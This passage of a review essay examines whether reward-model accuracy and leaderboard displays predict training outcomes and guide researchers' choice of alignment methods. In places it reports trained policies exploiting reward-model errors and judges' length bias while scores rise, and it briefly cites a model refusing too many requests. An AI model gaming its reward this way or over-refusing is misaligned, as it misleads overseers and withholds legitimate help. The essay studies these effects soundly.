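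Shang and colleagues used this idea to define a new version of accuracy that ignores errors where every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. As in the earlier study, they used another reward model in place of the true reward, though they saw the same trends when a GPT model judged the trained policies.

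This is better evidence than the earlier experiments on how far to trust accuracy for training, because it uses more reward models and none were built to demonstrate a claim. It suggests that accuracy is a weak guide and that adjusting it for the policy helps only a little.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these that had almost identical accuracy but opposite effects on the policy they were used to train. On the preference dataset HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B chose correctly 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%, and they were within a point of each other on two other tests, including RewardBench 2. When each provided the reward for training the same 8B policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but got much worse with RRM-32B, even though the reward went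 up in both runs.

The difference seemed to come from the reward models' reasoning. When a user says their presentation went badly, a reward model might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item and check whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

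They call the share of items with both a correct choice and sound reasoning the fidelity score. It had a much higher correlation than ordinary accuracy with the average performance of the trained policies:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

These numbers rest on very few reward models. The published results are consistent with a sample of seven, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. Without it, the remaining six give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Most of the apparent failure of accuracy therefore comes from one reward model. This failure matters because a developer who had chosen RRM-32B would have wasted a training run, but it doesn't show that accuracy is generally useless for reward models of this kind.

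Lai and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they invented the fidelity score and trained four of the seven reward models, two of them specifically to score well on it. Those two produced the best policy in their size class. But training Qwen3-14B only to choose correctly led to a slightly better policy (59.4 against 59.1), even though the model's fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Independent researchers would need to test the score on reward models that nobody trained with it in mind.

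### Benchmarks for particular uses

General benchmarks are built on the assumption that everyone would prefer the same answer. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each pair contains two good answers, but only one suits the particular user. The best reward model reached about 76% accuracy on the easiest of three subject areas.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether accuracy predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks of personal preference had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their new benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

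That claim is too strong. The comparison covers only six reward models, so a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both uses. Ma and colleagues report narrow error margins, but these apply to each reward model's accuracy, measured on hundreds of items, and not to the correlation across the six models.

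The PPO runs were also unusual because the policy had only half a billion parameters and the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, a policy can more easily exploit errors in the reward. Two of the six trained policies ended up worse on average than the untrained one, but all six reward models improved the answers in best-of-16 sampling.

The weak best-of-16 result is still a useful warning because it is so far below the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found. Their reward models varied much more in quality, and a program could check the answers to most of their tasks. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, found correlations in between: 0.63 between rankings on RewardBench 2 and rankings in best-of-N sampling, and 0.70 when its own rankings replaced RewardBench 2's. *PRMB* measured answer quality by similarity to a real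 counsellor's reply, which is a rough guide to whether the answer would help anyone. The difference of 0.07 is also far too small to show that a developer should switch leaderboards.

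## Whether researchers follow the table

A reward model's leaderboard accuracy can be a poor guide to PPO results, but this matters in practice only if developers use the leaderboard to choose reward models. The argument about columns also assumes that they do.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether researchers follow the table. In interviews, researchers describe what they think affects their choices. Publication records show what they chose, but seldom why. Some leaderboards have changed how they rank the same data, so researchers' choices can be compared before and after the change. The closest evidence to an experiment comes from a study of college rankings, but its subjects were choosing colleges, not AI methods.

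### Eight interviews

For *The Trust Paradox*, published in May 2026, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, all graduate students or postdocs, about how they choose language models. Three worked on natural language processing (NLP), two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one said that recommendations accounted for 90% of their usage. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One systems researcher used ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Participants who found a good enough model tended to keep it for later projects.

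These answers suggest that people don't act directly on displayed rankings, but rankings could still have a large indirect influence. A colleague who reads Arena may recommend its top model to someone who has never seen the ranking, and the interviews didn't trace where the peers got their opinions.

Rankings had a more direct effect on what the NLP researchers put in their papers. All three said reviewers expect a comparison with the top systems. One participant said reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, which an academic budget could not afford. This pressure can make a highly ranked method a standard baseline even among people who distrust the ranking. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Reward learning for language models is closer to NLP than to either of those fields, so its researchers probably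 feel the pressure too, but that inference is based on only three people.

Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show cost, and one called it the most important missing feature. Five already considered cost when choosing a model, so they had found prices without a column. A cost column would save them a search but wouldn't give them a new factor to consider. Participants who asked for the column also might not act on it.

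Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that five of them had barely heard of leaderboards. In the paper's summary chart, only six participants have this sceptical attitude and only three use rankings to narrow their options. The interviewer showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some participants may have formed their opinions during the interview. One person did all the interviewing and analysis, and recruited participants through one university department and personal contacts. Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to researchers in general.

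The bigger limitation is that participants were choosing finished models, not training methods. Someone choosing a chat model can try three in an afternoon, and at least half of the participants tested models themselves. Trying three training methods takes at least three training runs, and usually many more for tuning. Researchers choosing a method might therefore rely more on published scores, or on a colleague who has already got the code to work.

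### Concentration on a few benchmarks

Publication records cover far more people. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used data from Papers With Code to study 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task, they measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets, with the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality:

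G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. If 40 uses are split among four datasets as 24, 10, 4 and 2, the corrected value is 0.60.

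That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After controlling for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also borrowed popular datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used datasets made for that task.

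*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports a similar imbalance. Among NLP datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%.

These figures show that researchers concentrate on a few tests, but not that they follow the rankings on those tests. A researcher may use ImageNet because it is free, large and familiar to reviewers. Koch and colleagues add that some focus on shared datasets is healthy and that many datasets are too expensive for most groups to build. They say that evidence for benchmarks shaping the research agenda is beyond the scope of their paper.

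The records can't isolate the effect of columns either. That would require comparing tables that display different quantities, but Koch and colleagues counted only which datasets people used. The trend was also weakest in NLP, the field closest to language-model alignment, where even its direction depended on the statistical model.

Developers' choices can also influence the table. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. If a company picks a training method first and then advertises whichever benchmarks its model scores well on, popular methods will be correlated with high scores even if nobody chose a method by its score.

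### Learning curves and accuracy tables

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and publication counts to make a historical argument that comes closer to a claim about columns.

Their account of modern benchmarking begins with speech recognition. In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a contest between two systems. One followed hand-written rules, and the other used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, and the next year it won decisively against a larger field. Statistical methods then spread through AI research.

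This is fairly good evidence that scores can redirect a field. But DARPA planned to give the grant to the winner, so researchers had a reason to pursue accuracy whether or not they cared about a public ranking. Readers of an ordinary leaderboard get no grant for using the top method.

Koch and Peterson also describe how tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced the learning curves that were common in early machine learning papers. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so it shows which methods learn well from little data. Koch and Peterson argue that when readers expected these curves, researchers had an incentive to build methods that needed less data. *B-Pref* does the equivalent for reward learning by comparing results at different numbers of questions.

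After 2013, research on deep learning grew very quickly, while research on other methods stayed at about the same volume and so shrank as a share of the field. The disappearance of learning curves may have helped deep learning, which needs a lot of data, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much, if at all. Graphics processors made large neural networks practical to train, ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled images, and technology companies hired leading researchers and paid for bigger models. Koch and Peterson discuss all three of these causes.

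The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. A lead that large would probably have attracted attention however the organisers displayed the results. Researchers may also have stopped drawing learning curves because data had become plentiful, in which case the change in display was a result of the shift rather than a cause of it.

### AlpacaEval corrects for length

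The effect of display is easier to study when a leaderboard re-ranks its existing entries, because the models and the judgements stay the same. AlpacaEval did this in 2024. It gives each model 805 instructions, and an AI judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.

The judge favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's decisions:

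P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + d)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, ΔL is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of ΔL. φ measures how much length sways the judge, and d accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

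Suppose a model would win 30% of comparisons at equal length, but its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If φ is 0.6 and all the instructions are equally difficult, the length term adds about 0.46, which raises the win rate to 40%. The original leaderboard would show 40%, and the corrected one 30%.

The correction reduced the gap between GPT-4's concise and detailed answers to 41.9% against 51.6%. It also moved many entries a long way:

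| Entry | Average length | Original win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, trained with DPO | 2616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual's Mistral, trained with KTO | 2521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

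The corrected ranking correlated more closely with Arena's (0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models), but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues found the biggest losses among open models trained on human or AI preferences, which they consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. If so, developers were responding to the displayed score, and AlpacaEval would support the premise that people act on rankings.

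Another explanation is the preference data used in training. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert points out that GPT-4 had rated the answers in most popular preference datasets. Since GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers and answers like its own, a model trained on those ratings becomes wordier even if its developers never look at AlpacaEval. Guanaco, which fell furthest in the table, learned by imitating example answers and had no preference training. However, scores at that end of the leaderboard are so close that a small change can move an entry many places.

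Lambert wrote in a post that developers were using preference methods "mostly to boost scores like AlpacaEval". Lambert trains such models and so was well placed to notice this, but the post gives examples rather than a count.

### Evidence of a response to the correction

If developers follow the ranking, models should have become less wordy once longer answers stopped raising a model's score. Lambert wrote that the length correction "patches the incentives" and was working so far. But a later Interconnects post, *RLHF roundup*, describes the PPO models that Lambert, Ivison and colleagues had trained as still "extremely yappy", although they scored highly under the corrected measure.

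Researchers did adopt the new score. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, used length-corrected results to compare DPO with its variants. That shows a change in how people test methods, but not in the methods themselves. Some researchers were also working on length before AlpacaEval changed. Dubois and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and early 2024 that try to stop reward models from favouring long answers, so the correction can't explain all the later work on the problem.

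AlpacaEval records the average length of each entry's answers, so someone could check whether new entries gave shorter answers after the leaderboard began correcting for length. A convincing test would compare them with entries on a leaderboard without such a correction, since answer lengths might have changed anyway.

*Style Outweighs Substance* notes that the case for a new preference method often rests on the verdicts of AI judges, and finds that those verdicts don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Developers who follow a judge's ranking could therefore put a lot of work into improving style without improving much else.

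### Arena separates style from substance

Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, made a similar change in August 2024, after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did surprisingly well. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* says people would have expected the model to be nowhere near the top three in a test of peak ability.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the correction. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

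P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a model's strength, each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Before a final rescaling, z is the difference between the two answers divided by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

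Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next most important feature. For two otherwise equal models, an advantage of one unit on the rescaled length measure would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The corrected scores leave this advantage out. Here are some of the changes in rank, including those for a category of harder prompts:

| Model | Overall, original | Overall, corrected | Hard prompts, original | Hard prompts, corrected |
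|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The original table showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2-mini tied for sixth place. After the correction, they were 14 places apart, based on the same votes.

Neither order is definitively right. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when a longer answer explains its reasoning, so the correction could penalise a real strength. The correction also doesn't account for everything that wins votes. Interconnects attributes some of GPT-4o-mini's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude refusing too many requests, which none of the four features measures.

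The rank changes don't show what readers did next, but LMArena's 2025 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a hint about developers. It remarked that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and the site added emoji and sentiment to its controls. Developers might have moved on to features that the earlier correction didn't cover. Or they might have learned that users like a warmer tone, which would have happened without a leaderboard. LMArena cautions that this analysis, too, is observational.

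DAWNBench's time column is no easier to interpret, given the commercial motives of some entrants.

### Colleges in rank order and alphabetical order

The best causal evidence comes from outside AI. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has sometimes ranked American colleges and sometimes listed them alphabetically. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, treated such differences as natural experiments, meaning changes in what readers saw that no researcher had arranged.

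When the magazine printed explicit ranks, moving up one place increased a college's applications by one percentage point. When it listed colleges alphabetically, the ranking had no effect on applications, apparently because few readers used the published quality data and ranking method to work out the order themselves.

If AI researchers behave the same way, adding a cost column to a table sorted by accuracy may achieve little. Sorting by a score that includes cost should have more effect. This fits SNLI, where most models stayed large despite a column for size. It would also mean that the AlpacaEval and Arena corrections were stronger interventions than an extra column, because they changed the order of the models.

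Other studies suggest that readers pay attention to cut-offs. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, in *Perceptions of institutional quality*, estimate that applications fall by 2% to 6% when a college drops out of the top 50, with no sign of a matching drop in quality. Reback and Alter found that being in the top 25 was associated with 6% to 10% more applications but that the exact rank made no difference, according to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Study: University Rankings Influence Number and Competitiveness of Applicants*. This conflicts with Luca and Smith's finding that each place matters. On a leaderboard, the cut-off might be the bottom of the first screen, or the number of methods that fit in a paper's table of baselines.

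There are good reasons to expect rankings to influence researchers less than college applicants. A researcher can test several methods on a small problem before choosing one, whereas a student can't attend several colleges for a week each before applying. Students may also value the rank itself, because future employers and relatives will recognise the college's name. A method's rank brings its user no such prestige, except perhaps with reviewers.

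People who can judge quality for themselves may pay less attention to rankings. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* found no evidence that employers change the salaries they offer law graduates or the number they hire when a school's rank changes. Experienced alignment researchers choosing a training method are probably more like these employers than like college applicants, though students starting a first project and reviewers from other specialisms may be more like the applicants.

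We therefore can't infer much about AI from the size of the college effect. Luca and Smith's comparison between sorted and unsorted information is more likely to apply, since it concerns how people read a list rather than what is on it. A study could test this directly by giving researchers the same results in different orders and asking which methods they would try. Sadeghi and colleagues also recommend controlled experiments on leaderboard design.

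### How DPO spread

DPO is the hardest case to explain with the argument that leaderboard columns influence the choice of method. Researchers adopted it widely, and they usually say they chose it because it is simple and takes little compute, but no leaderboard column displayed either quality.

DPO appeared in May 2023. Its paper made clear that the method was simple and low-cost, and the inventors released their code. Yet Lambert notes that five months passed before Hugging Face released Zephyr Beta, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Zephyr's developers reported that it beat Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. More DPO models followed that autumn, and Lambert's 2024 roundup calls them the last major breakthrough in open alignment research.

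This timing favours the leaderboard explanation. DPO was as simple in May as in October, so simplicity alone can't account for the sudden interest. On this view, interest rose because DPO now had an impressive score.

But besides its score, Zephyr had a strong new base model, Mistral 7B, and a new preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which Lambert credits with enabling much progress in chat models. When new methods are slow to catch on, Lambert also blames a shortage of suitable data.

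Zephyr also showed that DPO needs a low learning rate. Its DPO stage used a peak rate of 0.0000005, one fortieth of the rate in the supervised stage before it. Someone who tried DPO at an ordinary fine-tuning rate could easily have concluded that the method didn't work. The original DPO paper had already listed a low default of 0.000001, but Zephyr provided a complete recipe for a chat model that people wanted to use, so anyone who copied it also got the learning rate. The score may have drawn people's attention, but it would have been much less useful to them without these details.

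A high score alone was not enough to keep a method in use. Lambert describes many papers from the same period that reported extraordinary results but produced no model that people kept using. One presented Direct Nash Optimization as state of the art on AlpacaEval. Lambert expected the methods that lasted to be those that came with useful models.

PPO is a better comparison because researchers had reason to think it scored higher. It had come out slightly ahead in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, including Lambert, and others had told Lambert privately that the advantage was well over 5%. Starling Beta, a model trained with PPO, ranked ten places higher on Arena than the model it started from. People who simply followed scores should have been moving to PPO.

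Many open-source developers stayed with DPO, partly for practical reasons. Lambert reports that some prominent researchers considered the open-source tools for large-scale reinforcement learning from human feedback largely broken. Lambert's team needed several weeks to get its own PPO code working. By contrast, TRL, a popular training library, already offered seven loss functions for its DPO trainer.

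Whether a method has good code can also depend partly on rankings, since library maintainers tend to add methods that are already popular. If Zephyr's score made DPO popular, it may also have led to better DPO code, which then attracted users who had never seen the score.

Companies with their own tests chose methods for other reasons. Qwen's developers reported that DPO improved results with human judges but lowered benchmark scores, and they used it anyway. Meta used both PPO and DPO for Llama 3 and found that they helped with reasoning and coding. Lambert had also heard from companies that replaced DPO with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Businesses can collect these ratings more easily than comparisons between two answers, an advantage that a table of scores wouldn't show.

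Most plausibly, a strong result got DPO noticed, and low cost and working code kept people using it. The evidence for this covers only one method and comes largely from one observer, who had helped to build TRL. People may also overstate practical reasons when they explain their choices, since "it was simple" sounds more considered than "it was at the top of the table". However, many kept using DPO when PPO appeared to score higher, which fits the explanation.

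DPO's history is therefore evidence against the strong claim that researchers adopt whichever method has the best displayed numbers, but it is weaker evidence against adding columns. DPO's inventors had every reason to advertise that it needed little compute, so readers could learn this without a column. Nobody has the same incentive to advertise that a method needed 200 tuning trials or 80,000 labelled images, so readers might learn about requirements like these only from a column.

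## What a reward-learning benchmark should report

Benchmark designers who want to report more than scores have to decide which columns to add and who will check them. The table below lists the quantities that can change a ranking or mislead someone who acts on it.

| Column | Unit | How to measure it | Who can check it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at stated tuning budgets | Points with a 95% interval, after 1, 5 and 50 trials | Log every trial and calculate the expected best score | Anyone with the log; the operator can rerun a few settings | Crediting a method with the gains from a longer search |
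| Search space and trials | Range of each hyperparameter, number of settings tried | Copy both from the tuning script and its log | The operator, but only by running the search | Comparing a tuned method with a neglected baseline |
| Tuning signal | "True reward", a named proxy or "none" | State what decided the settings and the stopping point | Anyone who reads the code; the operator can withhold the reward | Expecting the published score on a task with no reward function |
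| Total compute | GPU-hours on named hardware, for the final run and the whole search | Add up the job logs, including failed runs | The operator can repeat the final run | Mistaking a cheap final run for a cheap method |
| Human feedback | Number of labels or demonstrations, their source, person-hours | Count the data and time a sample of the work | Anyone can count published labels; nobody can check the hours | Mistaking more labels for a better algorithm |
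| Task-specific engineering | Person-hours, list of hand-written parts | Keep a timesheet and list scripts, detectors and judge instructions | Anyone can find the scripts in the code; nobody can check the hours | Mistaking scripts for learning |
| Downstream performance (reward models only) | Change in a named policy's score | Use the reward model for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO | The operator, by repeating the runs | Choosing an accurate reward model that trains policies badly |

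Filling in the score column takes little extra work, because a team only has to publish scores it would normally discard. A team that has tried 50 settings already has 50 scores, and it can use the expected-maximum formula to estimate the expected best score for any smaller budget.

A benchmark that uses human feedback should report more than the number of labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Two teams with 10,000 labels each could therefore be training on different signals. Developers also select and instruct annotators in very different ways, often without explaining why, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

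Papers already contain some of this information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers frequently reported the number of items and how annotators were recruited, but often left out annotators' training, pay and agreement. The column should therefore state whether the labels came from people, an AI judge or a program with access to the true reward. If they came from people, it should also give a measure of agreement.

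### Three readers of one table

Suppose three methods train a robot arm to pack boxes, and the score is the percentage of boxes packed correctly. The numbers are invented. Two of the methods, X and Y, collect their comparisons once and reuse them in every trial.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 1 trial | 58 ± 5 | 70 ± 2 | 66 ± 2 |
| Score after 5 trials | 71 ± 3 | 74 ± 2 | 69 ± 2 |
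| Score after 50 trials | 84 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hyperparameters searched | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Settings tried | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tuning signal | true reward | held-out comparisons | state divergence |
| GPU-hours, final run | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| GPU-hours, whole search | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Human feedback | 20,000 comparisons, 56 hours | 5,000 comparisons, 14 hours | 20 demonstrations, 3 hours |
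| Task-specific engineering | 10 hours | 10 hours | 60 hours, including a scripted grasp |
| Public policy after PPO with the reward model (starts at 40) | 61 | 68 | no reward model |

An ordinary leaderboard would show 84, 77 and 71, with X in first place.

A large laboratory can run X's 50 trials and collect 56 hours of labels. But its task has no reward function, so it can't choose settings the way X's inventors did. It could pay people to watch 20 attempts by each of the 50 policies, which takes about 17 hours at a minute per attempt. If scores and ratings follow the joint normal model used earlier, X's expected score is 58 plus 26 times the correlation between the ratings and true success. X then beats Y's 77 when the correlation is above about 0.73. The laboratory should choose X if it expects its raters to exceed that correlation, and Y otherwise.

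A small academic group with 200 GPU-hours can try five settings of X, six of Y or 20 of Z. Y scores about 74, while Z would score about 70. X would score at most 71, because that figure assumes access to the true reward. The gap between X and Y is within the margin of error, but Y needs a quarter of the labels, so the group should choose Y.

Only specialists can judge a third team's task, and they have four hours to spare. That rules out X and Y. Z is feasible if an engineer can spend 60 hours on the script. If not, the team can see from the table that none of the three methods suits it. Someone who only wants to download a reward model should take Y's, even though X has the higher headline score.

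### AlgoPerf

The closest working example is AlgoPerf, an MLCommons benchmark that ranks training algorithms, which are rules for updating a neural network's parameters. Every entry trains the same networks on the same hardware, and the organisers measure how long each takes to reach a target.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) describes two sets of rules for tuning. Under external tuning, contributors supply a range for each hyperparameter, and the organisers try a small, fixed number of settings and count only the fastest. Under self-tuning, an algorithm has to do any tuning during the timed run.

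To combine the tasks, the organisers compare each entry's time with the fastest time on that task:

ρ(τ) = share of tasks the entry finishes within τ times the fastest time

The score is the average of ρ(τ) as τ goes from 1 to an upper limit. With a limit of 4, an algorithm that is fastest on half the tasks and fails on the rest scores 0.5, while one that takes twice the fastest time on every task scores 0.67. Reliability therefore raises the score more than occasional speed does.

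*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which attracted 18 entries from ten teams. For external tuning, the organisers tried five settings per task and repeated the search with five random seeds. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, although it was fastest on only two of the eight tasks. Under self-tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat its baseline, by about 8%.

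The organisers also calculated that the self-tuning winner would have come eighth under the external rules. On the seven tasks that both it and the external baseline could train, it was still about 10% faster, using one machine instead of five. Its rank therefore depended heavily on whether other entries could try several settings in parallel.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer round with 13 self-tuning entries and nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was named AdEMAMix, after an algorithm that adds a longer memory of past updates to AdamW, a standard method. But the entry phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, and the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000, so it behaved almost exactly like plain AdamW. An entry that did use the longer memory came twelfth. Readers who saw only the names and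 ranks would have wrongly credited AdEMAMix with second place.

The researchers then tried 100 settings of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time it needed, so a score of 2 means finishing in half the allowance. Runs that would need more than twice the allowance scored 0.

| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
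| Hyperparameters searched | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Median setting | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Best single setting for all tasks | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Best setting for each task | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.40 |

Muon is the best choice for someone who can tune thoroughly for every task, and NAdamW is the best for someone who wants one setting for all tasks. DiLoCo came last on the official leaderboard, but it had the highest expected score for anyone limited to five trials or fewer, because only 1% of its settings failed badly, compared with at least 70% for each of the others.

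In these real results, as in the invented ones, the winner differs for each kind of reader. The results depend on the search ranges the researchers chose, and some finishing times are projected from incomplete runs.

### More results and adjustable weights

*MetaLead*, published in January 2026, records every result in a paper. It uses 43 papers from which an earlier dataset had taken only the best results. Including the rest increased the number of entries from 295 to 3,568, of which 1,919 are baselines and 840 are variations on a proposed method. Readers can then see whether similar versions of a method did almost as well as the winning one. The dataset also lists training and test data separately, so readers can tell when a method was tested on unfamiliar data.

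However, it can contain only what researchers published, so it omits a team's abandoned runs. Compiling it by hand was also slow. The best language model tested for the job, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rebuilt fewer than half of the leaderboards even when it could choose from a list of possible names. Newer models would probably do better. The study did not test whether a fuller record changes which methods researchers choose.

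On Dynaboard, the leaderboard with adjustable weights, the operator runs every model on identical virtual hardware. The operator can therefore measure old models when a new column is added, which is impossible if contributors send in only their scores. Submitting a typical model takes about ten lines of code.

Dynaboard's results also show that combining columns can rank a poor model too high. A baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 100 for fairness and robustness, because changing a name or adding a typing error never changes its output. On the sentiment task, it ranked above FastText under the default weights, although its performance score was 36 and FastText's was 53. A reward-learning table could similarly overrate a policy that acts at random, since it needs no labels, tuning or engineering. Designers should therefore set a minimum performance score that a method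 must reach before low resource use can improve its rank.

### What checklists have achieved

Conferences have been asking authors about tuning and compute for several years. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors used the checklist to report whether their paper gave its hyperparameter ranges, number of search trials, running time and other details.

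Authors reported eight of ten items more often than the 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had read. This comparison favors the checklist, because researchers checked the older papers by hand but took the later authors' word. After this initial rise, the rates barely changed over the year that the data cover. Authors also didn't have to include any of the information, only to state whether they had, and the conferences did not publish the forms.

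Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box without checking. They also cite a count from NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions.

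*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), which describes the same conference, reports that error bars were marked "not applicable" for 36% of papers. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. At two of the later conferences, 77% of reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful, though the question was worded differently.

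A checklist's wording can also leave gaps. The 2024 NeurIPS form, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), asks whether a paper describes the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment. An author could truthfully answer "yes" and leave out every failed run.

Reporting on finished models is no better. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for was available. If a new column were optional, contributors would probably leave it mostly blank.

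### The burden on small groups

More columns mean more work, especially for small groups. Reuel and colleagues argue that asking people to fill in new forms duplicates effort, and that such documentation has not caught on in the past. Their system fills in most fields automatically from existing records. Training software could similarly count trials and add up GPU-hours as it runs, so contributors would enter only the source of the labels, the tuning signal and the engineering.

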